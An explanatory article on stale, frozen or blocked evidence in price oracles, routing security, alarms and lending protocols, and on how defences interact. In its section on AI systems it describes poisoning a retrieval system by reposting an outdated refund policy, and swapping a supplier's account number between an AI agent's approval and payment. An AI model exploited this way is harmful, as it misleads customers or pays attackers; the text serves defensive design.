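A frozen feed can cause losses even when the original message was honest and nobody tampered with it. In May 2022, Luna, the currency of the Terra blockchain, fell to fractions of a cent, little more than a month after peaking at almost $120. The lending services Venus and Blizz Finance accepted Luna as collateral and took its price from a Chainlink feed. According to Rekt's *Blizz Finance, Venus Protocol*, this feed had a built-in minimum of $0.10.

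According to Venus Protocol, the feed reached a price floor at about 09:20 UTC on 12 May, and Chainlink suspended it with the price at $0.107. Venus kept its Luna market open while the real price kept falling. Venus said in a statement quoted by The Record's *Collapse of Luna cryptocurrency leads to $11 million exploit on Venus Protocol* that two accounts had deposited 230 million Luna and borrowers had taken out around $13.5 million.

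| | At the frozen price of $0.107 | At the market price of $0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the Luna | $24.6 million | $2.3 million |
| Amount borrowed | $13.5 million | $13.5 million |
| Collateral as a share of the debt | 182% | 17% |

The debt exceeded the market value of the collateral by 11.2 million dollars, in line with the loss of about 11 million in The Record's headline. Liquidation offered no protection because Venus would have used the same frozen price to decide whether a loan was in trouble, and at 182% these loans looked safe.

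Blizz Finance lost everything in its lending pools, about $8.3 million according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Unexpected oracle data in the wake of Terra blockchain halt*. crypto.news' *Terra (LUNA) Fiasco* quotes the Blizz team as saying that a time lock, which delays changes to the contract, kept them from pausing it before the attackers emptied it. Venus had authorized a group of key holders to pause immediately, but still lost millions before they did.

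Chainlink described the floor as a circuit breaker, according to AMBCrypto's *Chainlink*. A floor protects borrowers from an absurdly low false price, but this low price was real. The breaker stopped the price feed but not lending, so the contracts kept treating the last price as current.

Luna's market price was 91% below the frozen price, but a smaller gap would have been enough for a borrower to profit. If a lender requires collateral worth 150% of a loan, a borrower can take out two thirds of the collateral's listed value. Before fees, a borrower can then profit by buying the collateral, borrowing against it and abandoning the collateral whenever the market price is more than a third below the frozen one.

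Zbandut and Goldstein treat delay and manipulation as separate ways a price feed can harm a lender's depositors. They compare the recorded value of the depositors' claims with the money that selling the assets would bring. A price frozen at a high level hides the difference. Depositors who withdraw while that price remains in place can take out their full listed share, and those who stay bear the loss.

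### Update intervals and deviation triggers

Blockchain price feeds usually publish a new price when the market has moved by more than a set percentage since the last update (a deviation trigger) or when a set time has passed, even if the price has barely moved (a heartbeat).

Suppose the deviation trigger is 0.5% and the heartbeat is one hour. If the latest price is 50 minutes old, the market may have been calm or the feed may have failed, and the contract cannot distinguish the two cases. It can reject prices above a set age, but a limit below one hour would also reject valid prices whenever the market was calm. With a limit of 65 minutes, the contract could still lend at the old price for more than an hour after a failure. A five-minute heartbeat would allow a much tighter limit, but the feed would need at least 288 updates a day instead of 24, and each update costs a transaction fee.

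An age limit would eventually have blocked the suspended Luna price. It would not help if a feed kept publishing its minimum price with a new timestamp every hour, because each message would pass the age check even though the price was out of date. The contract therefore also has to check whether the price has reached the lowest or highest value the feed can report.

### Outdated documents in AI systems

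In many AI systems, a search program selects the passages that best match a question, and a language model writes an answer from them. The search program usually converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then scores each passage by how close its list is to the question's. Two versions of a refund policy that differ only in saying "60 days" or "30 days" would get nearly the same score, because the score measures how well the topic matches, not whether the policy still applies.

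Suppose a shop shortened its refund period from 60 days to 30. The new policy is on one page, but the old one is still on five others, such as help articles and forum answers. If the six passages match a customer's question equally well and the program retrieves three at random, it has a 50% chance of missing the new policy. Even when it retrieves the new policy, the other two passages contradict it. Retrieving all six guarantees that the model receives the new policy, but also gives it five passages that state the old one.

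Counting the passages that agree would be a mistake here for the same reason as counting copied road reports. The five old pages all derive from one decision, which the shop has since reversed. A model that reads only old pages may also answer very confidently, since nothing in them suggests doubt.

A customer who wants a late refund can exploit this by reposting the old policy where the search program will find it. The shop did publish that text, so it would pass a check of its origin. The false comments in the tests by Li, Wu and colleagues contradicted the pages they appeared on, so a careful reader could have caught them. With the old policy, there is no such contradiction to notice unless the program also retrieves the new one.

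Preferring recent documents does not reliably exclude outdated ones, because the date on a file is often the date of its last upload. Reposting the old policy would make it appear to be the newest document. A strict preference for recent text also lets whoever publishes last control the answer, even if they publish a forgery.

The shop could instead record when each policy applies and which policy replaced it. The search program could then exclude expired text before ranking the rest. The shop should keep the old policy, because it may still apply to purchases made before the change. It must also link each copy to the policy it came from, because if it marks only the original page as replaced, the five copies remain in use.

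### The gap between a check and an action

A condition can also change after a system checks it and before the system acts. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. For example, a program might confirm that a file is harmless and then open it by name, which lets an attacker replace the file in between. Even a short gap offers little protection if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling within the gap, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

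Human approval has the same weakness. Suppose an AI agent asks a manager to approve a payment to a supplier, then looks up the supplier's account number again when it sends the money. An attacker who changes the number in the meantime receives the payment the manager approved for the supplier. The agent can prevent this by tying the approval to the exact amount and account number, so that a change to either cancels the approval.

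Even an approval tied to its contents can go out of date. If the supplier cancels the order an hour later, the amount and account number will still match. The agent also has to recheck, just before paying, the conditions that made the payment appropriate. More generally, Singh (2026) shows in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that approving an AI system once and never rechecking it cannot guarantee how the system will behave afterwards.

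Rechecking a value before acting on it still leaves a small gap in which the value can change. A system can fully close that gap only by combining the check and the action into one step that nothing can interrupt, such as a blockchain transaction. This keeps the stored value from changing between the check and the action, but it doesn't ensure that the value reflects the market. A lender that reads a price and pays out a loan in one transaction can still lose money if the price is stale, as in the Luna case.

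### Expiry and decay

A system that cannot recheck a fact can limit how long it relies on that fact. The right expiry time depends on how quickly the fact changes and how many errors the system can tolerate. Suppose entries in a supplier list become wrong at a constant rate, and half are wrong after 30 days. The probability that an entry is still right after t days is then 2^(−t/30).

| Required probability that an entry is right | Expiry time |
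|---|---|
| 50% | 30 days |
| 90% | 4.6 days |
| 95% | 2.2 days |

An operator who wants to be 95% sure of each entry therefore has to recheck the list about every two days, even though the typical entry lasts a month. An attacker who knows when entries expire can also make a change just after a check, when the next check is furthest away.

Evidence can also lose weight gradually. In the traffic service example, seven independent reports raise the probability of a blockage from 1% to 95.7%, just enough to close the road. The service can reduce their weight by halving the logarithm of their combined likelihood ratio every 20 minutes. Alternatively, it can estimate how long blockages last and move the probability itself halfway back to 1% every 20 minutes.

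| Minutes since the reports | Evidence halves every 20 minutes | Probability moves halfway back to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| 20 | 32% | 48% |
| 40 | 6% | 25% |
| 60 | 3% | 13% |

The two methods use the same half-life but give very different results. The second is better if the service knows how quickly blockages clear, because the reports remain good evidence about the past and only the road has changed. The first is simpler and needs no model of the road, but it treats the reports as if they had been weaker from the start.

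In both methods, a fixed half-life suits some blockages better than others. Crews may clear a stalled car in ten minutes but need a week for a landslide. Without new reports, the service would send drivers towards the landslide within the hour.

Decay also does not protect against fresh false reports. With the first method, an attacker who sends one false report every 3.5 minutes can close the road after about 42 minutes and keep it closed indefinitely if the service treats each report as independent.

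### Acting or refusing when evidence is missing

A system that rejects stale evidence often has no other evidence to use, so it needs a default. It fails open if it proceeds without the evidence and fails closed if it refuses to proceed. Either default is reasonable when evidence goes missing by accident, but an attacker who can block evidence can exploit both.

A web browser can check whether the issuer of a website's certificate has withdrawn it, perhaps because a thief stole the matching key. The browser fails open if it accepts the certificate when no answer arrives. A thief who controls the victim's connection can then defeat the check by blocking the request.

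Missing evidence should therefore count as evidence. Suppose 1 in 1,000 payments is fraudulent and a security check fails to return a result for 1% of honest payments. If fraudsters block the result every time, a missing result is 100 times as likely for a fraudulent payment as for an honest one, which raises the probability of fraud from 0.1% to 9.1%.

Suppose also that accepting a fraudulent payment costs the shop $500 and refusing an honest one costs $5. At a fraud probability of 0.1%, accepting costs 50 cents on average and refusing costs almost $5. At 9.1%, accepting costs about $45 and refusing costs about $4.50. The shop should therefore refuse payments with no result, even though most of them are honest. If the check failed for 10% of honest payments instead, a missing result would be much weaker evidence of fraud, so blocking is easier to recognise when the channel is reliable.

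A competitor can exploit that policy by blocking the result for everyone. The shop then refuses every payment, and honest customers go elsewhere. During such a blackout, a missing result no longer distinguishes fraudulent payments from honest ones, so the likelihood ratio falls to 1 and accepting becomes cheaper again. The shop could accept payments whenever nearly all results are missing, but a fraudster with enough control could then cause a blackout to get a payment through.

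An attacker can block evidence simply by delaying it. Price updates on a blockchain are transactions that compete with others for limited space. Zbandut and Goldstein note that this competition becomes more intense and expensive in a crisis. Updates may therefore slow down just when prices move fastest, and an attacker can worsen the delay by paying for the space.

A system can reduce the damage by choosing a separate default for each action. A lender whose price feed has stopped can still accept repayments and extra collateral, since neither increases its risk, while refusing new loans. Choosing a default for liquidations is harder. If the lender continues them at the old price, it may sell the collateral of borrowers who are no longer in trouble, but if it suspends them, bad loans can grow.

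Kubernetes' default also depends on the direction of the change. When some copies of a program do not report their load, Kubernetes counts them as idle if it is considering adding copies and as exactly at the target load if it is considering removing some. Suppose the target load is 50%, two copies report 90%, and two others report nothing. The average over all four is 45%, so Kubernetes adds no copies. This prevents a few missing reports from causing a large and expensive change. But if an attacker has stopped two overloaded copies from reporting, Kubernetes still adds no copies and the site stays slow.

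## How the defences weaken one another

Kubernetes' rule for missing reports prevents needless expansion, but it also lets an attacker keep a site slow by stopping two overloaded copies from reporting. Many other defences have similar side effects. They limit one attack by making the system slower, less sensitive or quicker to discard evidence, which may help another attack.

Defences can also disable one another directly. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024), a study of protections for AI models, explains that one defence may rely on an effect that another removes, or make changes that another overrides. Clipping could cause such a conflict with the one-shot test that Kurt and colleagues ran beside CUSUM to catch short bursts, because that test needs very strong evidence in a single update. If the test requires a weight of 4 but the system has already clipped every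 update to 2, it can never raise an alarm. The designer could run the test on the unclipped evidence, but one forged reading could then set it off. If the test only refers cases to a person, a forged reading can't trigger an action by itself, but it adds to the reviewers' work.

### Averages that create stale prices

A time-weighted average protects a lender from a brief false price because older prices still count. After a real crash, the average is too high for the same reason.

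Suppose the price of ETH falls from 2,000 to 1,000 dollars and stays there. A lender values collateral at its average price over the last 30 blocks and lends up to two thirds of that value. One block after the fall, the average is still 1,967 dollars. A borrower can buy 1 ETH for 1,000 dollars, borrow 1,311 dollars against it and abandon the ETH. Before fees, this remains profitable for 14 blocks. A 300-block average would cut the effect of a one-block spike by 90%, but borrowers could exploit the crash for 149 blocks.

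Bai and colleagues also warn that the delay and error of a long window allow arbitrage attacks. Using several price services doesn't fully solve this. *Exploring Vulnerabilities and Concerns in Solana Smart Contracts* (2025) warns that they may also be too slow to reflect a sudden real change.

### Blocking updates until protection expires

Expiry limits the harm from outdated information, but an attacker who can block updates can make true information expire. *Stalloris* (Hlavacek, Jeitner and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this against RPKI, a system of signed records that state which network may announce which internet addresses. Networks use the records to reject false routes that would divert traffic to an attacker.

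Their software fetches the records every ten minutes to an hour and keeps copies, most of which are valid for 24 hours. If it cannot renew a record before the copy expires, the route's status becomes "unknown" and routers accept the route without the check. Hlavacek and colleagues found that 47% of the public repositories were vulnerable to one version of this attack. Those repositories held records for about 60% of the RPKI-protected addresses in IPv4, the older and still common address system. The attack was highly practical for only about 3% of the protected addresses.

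The difficulty of the attack depends on both how long a record lasts and how often the software tries to renew it. Suppose an attacker can block each renewal attempt with 99% probability, independently of the others.

| Lifetime of record | Time between attempts | Attempts to block | Chance of blocking them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1 hour | 24 | 79% |
| 24 hours | 10 minutes | 144 | 24% |
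| 48 hours | 10 minutes | 288 | 6% |

A longer lifetime makes it harder to erase a true record, but it also helps an attacker who wants to keep an outdated one in use. If a network withdraws an authorisation, anyone who blocks the update can keep the old authorisation in force for up to 48 hours instead of 24.

Networks could treat a missing record as proof that a route is invalid. Hlavacek and colleagues point out that blocking one repository would then cut off every network whose records it holds, possibly many more than the attacker wanted to hijack. They mainly recommend hosting the repositories on platforms that are hard to disconnect.

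A system can also gradually give old evidence less weight. *Oracle-Parametrized Constant Function Market Makers* (2026) suggests this for trading pools that take prices from an outside source. The pool would give a new outside price almost full weight, then rely more on its own price as the outside one aged. This protects the people who fund the pool from traders who exploit an outdated quote. But a large trade can distort the pool's own price, so a lender that used the combined price would become more exposed to spikes the longer an attacker blocked the outside source.

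### What each defence costs

The table lists the main defences, the attacks each one limits and the attacks each one can assist. The last column lists each defence's drawbacks when nobody is attacking.

| Defence | Limits | Can assist | Cost without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer averaging window | Spikes | Borrowing at a stale price; short on-off bursts | Late response to real changes |
| Clipping | Spikes from single readings | On-off attacks, because each harmful burst counts for less | Slower response to emergencies |
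| Persistence rule | Spikes shorter than the required run | On-off attacks that stop one step early | Later alarms |
| One-shot test beside a running total | On-off attacks with strong bursts | Spikes meant to cause false alarms | More false alarms |
| Fast loss of trust | On-off attacks | Forged failures that discredit an honest party | Exclusion after accidental faults |
| Hysteresis | Forced switching by small swings | Spikes and stale evidence, because a false conclusion lasts longer | The state outlasts the event |
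| Dwell time | Rapid forced switching | Attacks timed just after a change | Mistakes last until the wait ends |
| Expiry | Stale evidence | Blocking updates to erase a true conclusion | Frequent rechecking |
| Circuit breaker | Large spikes | Deliberate trips that stop the service | Stops during a genuine crash |
| Human review | Wrong automatic actions | Flooding of reviewers | Staff time and delay |

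Some of these drawbacks are worth accepting even if nobody attacks. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) reports that a 14-second delay before sounding an alarm reduced false alarms in intensive care by 50%, and a 19-second delay reduced them by 67%. However, a patient in real danger also waits that much longer for help.

### A system worked by hand

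Suppose a system adds up the evidence it receives in each period. It enters a state, such as "road closed", when the total reaches 5, and leaves it when the total falls to 1 or below. The table shows the total in each of the first seven periods. Evidence expires only in the last row.

| Evidence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single 6, no cap | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
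| A single 6, cap of 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A 6 every period, cap of 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| +2 and −2 in turn | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Three 2s, expiry at age 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Without a cap, one false 6 closes the road at once, and it stays closed until contrary evidence arrives. A cap of 2 per period prevents this, but it also delays closure from period 1 to period 3 when a real landslide produces a 6 every period.

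The alternating evidence never brings the total above 2. To catch it, the designer adds a rule that raises an alarm after three positive periods in any six, and this rule fires in period 5. But the rule ignores the size of the evidence, so three false reports worth 0.1 each would also set it off. It can also fire by accident. If 10% of normal periods are positive, about 1.6% of six-period windows meet the condition, and if 20% are positive, almost 10% do.

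In the last row, three genuine 2s close the road in period 3. No more evidence arrives, so the total falls to 4, 2 and 0 in periods 5, 6 and 7, and the road reopens in period 7. Reopening is right if crews have cleared the road, but wrong if an attacker is blocking the reports. With a single threshold of 5, the road would have reopened in period 5. Hysteresis therefore forces the attacker to block reports for two more periods, but it also keeps a cleared road closed for that much longer.

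The cap and the expiry rule can also together disable the system. Each piece of evidence counts for four periods, so with a cap of 2 the total can never exceed 8. If the designer lowers the cap to 1 to be safer, the total can never exceed 4, and no amount of evidence will close the road. The cap multiplied by the number of periods that evidence lasts must therefore be at least the entry threshold. Even with a cap of 2, a weak but genuine signal of 1 per period never raises the total above 4, although without expiry it would close the road in period 5.

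Some defences do reinforce each other, such as the cap and separate thresholds. Suppose a system has no expiry or counting rule, and an attacker wants to open and close the road as often as possible. With the cap but a single threshold of 5, the attacker can change the state every period by moving the total between 4 and 6. With separate thresholds but no cap, the attacker can do the same with evidence of +6 and −6. With both defences, each change takes at least two periods.

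### Two safeguards that produced a false price

In March 2026, two safeguards on the lending service Aave combined to cause wrongful liquidations, though nobody attacked it. Aave accepts the token wstETH as collateral. The token represents ETH that earns rewards, so its exchange rate against a related token, stETH, rises slowly. Aave caps this rate so that an attacker cannot inflate it and borrow too much. The cap is a stored past rate plus an allowance for growth since the date of that rate. A second safeguard limits increases in the stored rate to 3% every three days.

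*Post-Mortem*, by Chaos Labs, which operated the updates, explains how these rules conflicted. The stored rate was 1.1572, and an update was supposed to replace it with the rate from seven days earlier, about 1.2282. The 3% limit reduced the new value to 1.1919, but the system still dated it seven days back. It therefore added only a week's growth to a rate that was too low, and the resulting cap was about 1.1939. Aave used this cap instead of the true rate of about 1.229, which undervalued the collateral by 2.85%.

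That was enough to liquidate about 10,938 wstETH from 34 accounts. LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* (2026) puts the value at roughly $26.6 million. According to Chaos Labs, liquidators gained about 499 ETH from bonuses and the low price, and Aave was left with no unpaid loans.

The same cap can also be far too high if nobody updates it. In April, LlamaRisk (2026) found that the cap for wstETH on Polygon, another blockchain, was 13.84% above the true rate after 803 days without an update. The cap for sUSDe, a token that earns interest on dollar-linked deposits, was 52.31% above the true rate after 458 days. Aave treated sUSDe loans as safe up to 94% of the collateral's value, so an attacker who pushed the rate up to the cap could, in the worst case, have owed about $143 against collateral worth $100.

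A participant in Aave's forum asked whether a circuit breaker could pause liquidations after an unusual fall in the rate. Chaos Labs replied that this could interfere with the cap, which must be able to fall below the market rate to reject a manipulated rate. Chaos Labs planned instead to reject any update that would set the cap below the current rate plus expected growth. If an attacker had already inflated the current rate, this check could reject a correct update and leave an older, looser cap in place.

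### Waiting for more complete evidence

In *Allostatic Control Systems*, Nguy (2026) simulated one way to guard against unreliable early evidence by waiting for more to arrive, and it made decisions slightly worse.

The simulated system acts on a case when its score reaches a threshold, then adjusts the threshold using feedback on which decisions were right. The penalty is 1 for an unnecessary action and 2 for a missed case. Over 4,000 decisions, the share of cases that need action changes from 35% to 15%, then to 65% and back to 35%, so the best threshold changes too. Feedback on each decision has a 75% chance of ever arriving, and it usually arrives after a delay.

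Nguy divided the decisions into cohorts of 50. The system could use a cohort only after at least 35 of its outcomes (70%) had arrived. It used the oldest eligible cohort first, used each only once, and discarded any still unused 300 decisions after it ended. For comparison, another version adjusted its threshold by the same formula but used the latest outcomes without waiting.

In 100 paired runs, the version that waited had a 1.51% higher average cost than the version that didn't. It did worse in 71 runs and better in 24. Even a fixed threshold had a lower average cost than the version that waited.

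Part of the problem was that 16.3% of cohorts could never reach 35 known outcomes. Many others reached that number only after their evidence was out of date. An average cohort had enough outcomes for a check about 200 decisions after it began, and each check could move the threshold by at most 0.01. Nguy also calculated the result for an ideal system that was given the best threshold but could move its own no faster. It beat the version that didn't wait by 5.0% if it detected each change immediately, but a lag of 150 decisions removed the whole advantage.

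Making the requirement stricter almost stopped the system from adapting. When a cohort needed 90% of its outcomes, about 71 of the 80 cohorts in each run expired unused, and on average 78.55 of 79 checks left the threshold unchanged.

The simulation included no attacker, but its results suggest how one could freeze the threshold. When the chance of learning an outcome fell from 75% to 60%, about 65 cohorts expired unused and about 74 of 79 checks left the threshold unchanged. An attacker could have the same effect by suppressing one in five of the outcomes that would otherwise arrive. Freezing the threshold did little harm in this simulation because adapting it had brought little benefit.

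The result applies to the whole set of rules, so it does not show how much of the loss came from waiting and how much from using the oldest cohort first. It also does not show that waiting is always harmful. When conditions changed every 100 decisions, the version that waited had a 0.6% lower cost than the one that did not, though the experiment did not isolate the reason. A fixed threshold did better than both versions.

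### How to test a complete rule

A designer who tests each defence separately will miss these interactions, so every test should use the complete rule with the same settings. Otherwise the designer could report a high threshold's resistance to spikes alongside a low threshold's speed in emergencies, although no real system could have both.

Defences should be tested against an attacker who knows their settings. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) ran attacks on a small water treatment plant. An accumulating test based on a simple model of the plant detected every attack they first tried. But an attacker who adapted to the detector could make the water acidic enough to damage equipment without raising an alarm. This took less than three minutes against a linear model and more than five against the best model they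 tested.

An attacker who adapts to every threshold is never caught, so detectors can't be compared here in the usual way, by plotting the share of attacks they catch against their false-alarm rate. Urbina and colleagues instead plot the worst damage an undetected attacker can do per unit of time against the average time between false alarms. In another experiment, the attacker falsified a tank's water level to make it overflow. An accumulating test prevented the overflow with one false alarm every 170 minutes, while a one-shot test needed thresholds so low that false alarms were very frequent.

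The test must also account for timing. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) considers thresholds that change over time and assumes that the attacker can calculate them and begin at the most damaging moment. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) proposes making this harder by changing the threshold at random from one period to the next. A fair test of that defence would give the attacker the range of possible thresholds and their probabilities, but not the current threshold.

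The next table lists a minimum set of tests, all with the same settings.

| Test | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Normal operation | Time between false conclusions; cases sent to reviewers per day |
| Genuine events, strong and weak | Delay before the right conclusion; share of events missed |
| Spike | Forged items needed for a false conclusion; how long that conclusion lasts |
| Alternating evidence | Worst undetected damage per day; number of forced switches |
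| Replayed, frozen or blocked evidence | How long a false conclusion survives; how long updates must stop before a true one disappears |

Designers should count false conclusions for the whole rule, because small error rates in individual checks can add up. *Output-Only Identification and Spectral Monitoring of Coupled Feedback Networks* (2026) simulated a monitor that checked 20 connections in 151 overlapping windows. Even with a strict threshold for each check, the monitor raised a false alarm in 90% of the runs with no change. A higher threshold and a longer persistence rule reduced this to 10%, but the strictest version missed 18 of 40 real changes, while the loosest missed none.

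Urbina and colleagues recommend measuring false alarms with records from real operation, because simulations leave out much of what goes wrong by accident. Simulations are better for measuring damage, because it isn't safe to let an attacker flood a working plant.

The important figure for reviewers is their load under attack relative to their capacity. If a team can check 200 cases a day and normally receives 150, an attacker who adds 100 a day makes the queue grow by 50 a day, and after ten days a new case waits two and a half days. The designer should therefore repeat the other tests with the queue full and include that wait in the delay on genuine events. An attacker may also combine methods, for example by blocking updates until a true conclusion expires and then sending a spike.

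Any change to a setting calls for rerunning every test, including those for attacks the change was not meant to affect. In the worked system, lowering the cap from 2 to 1 would improve every spike test result, and only the test with a genuine event would show that the system can no longer close the road.
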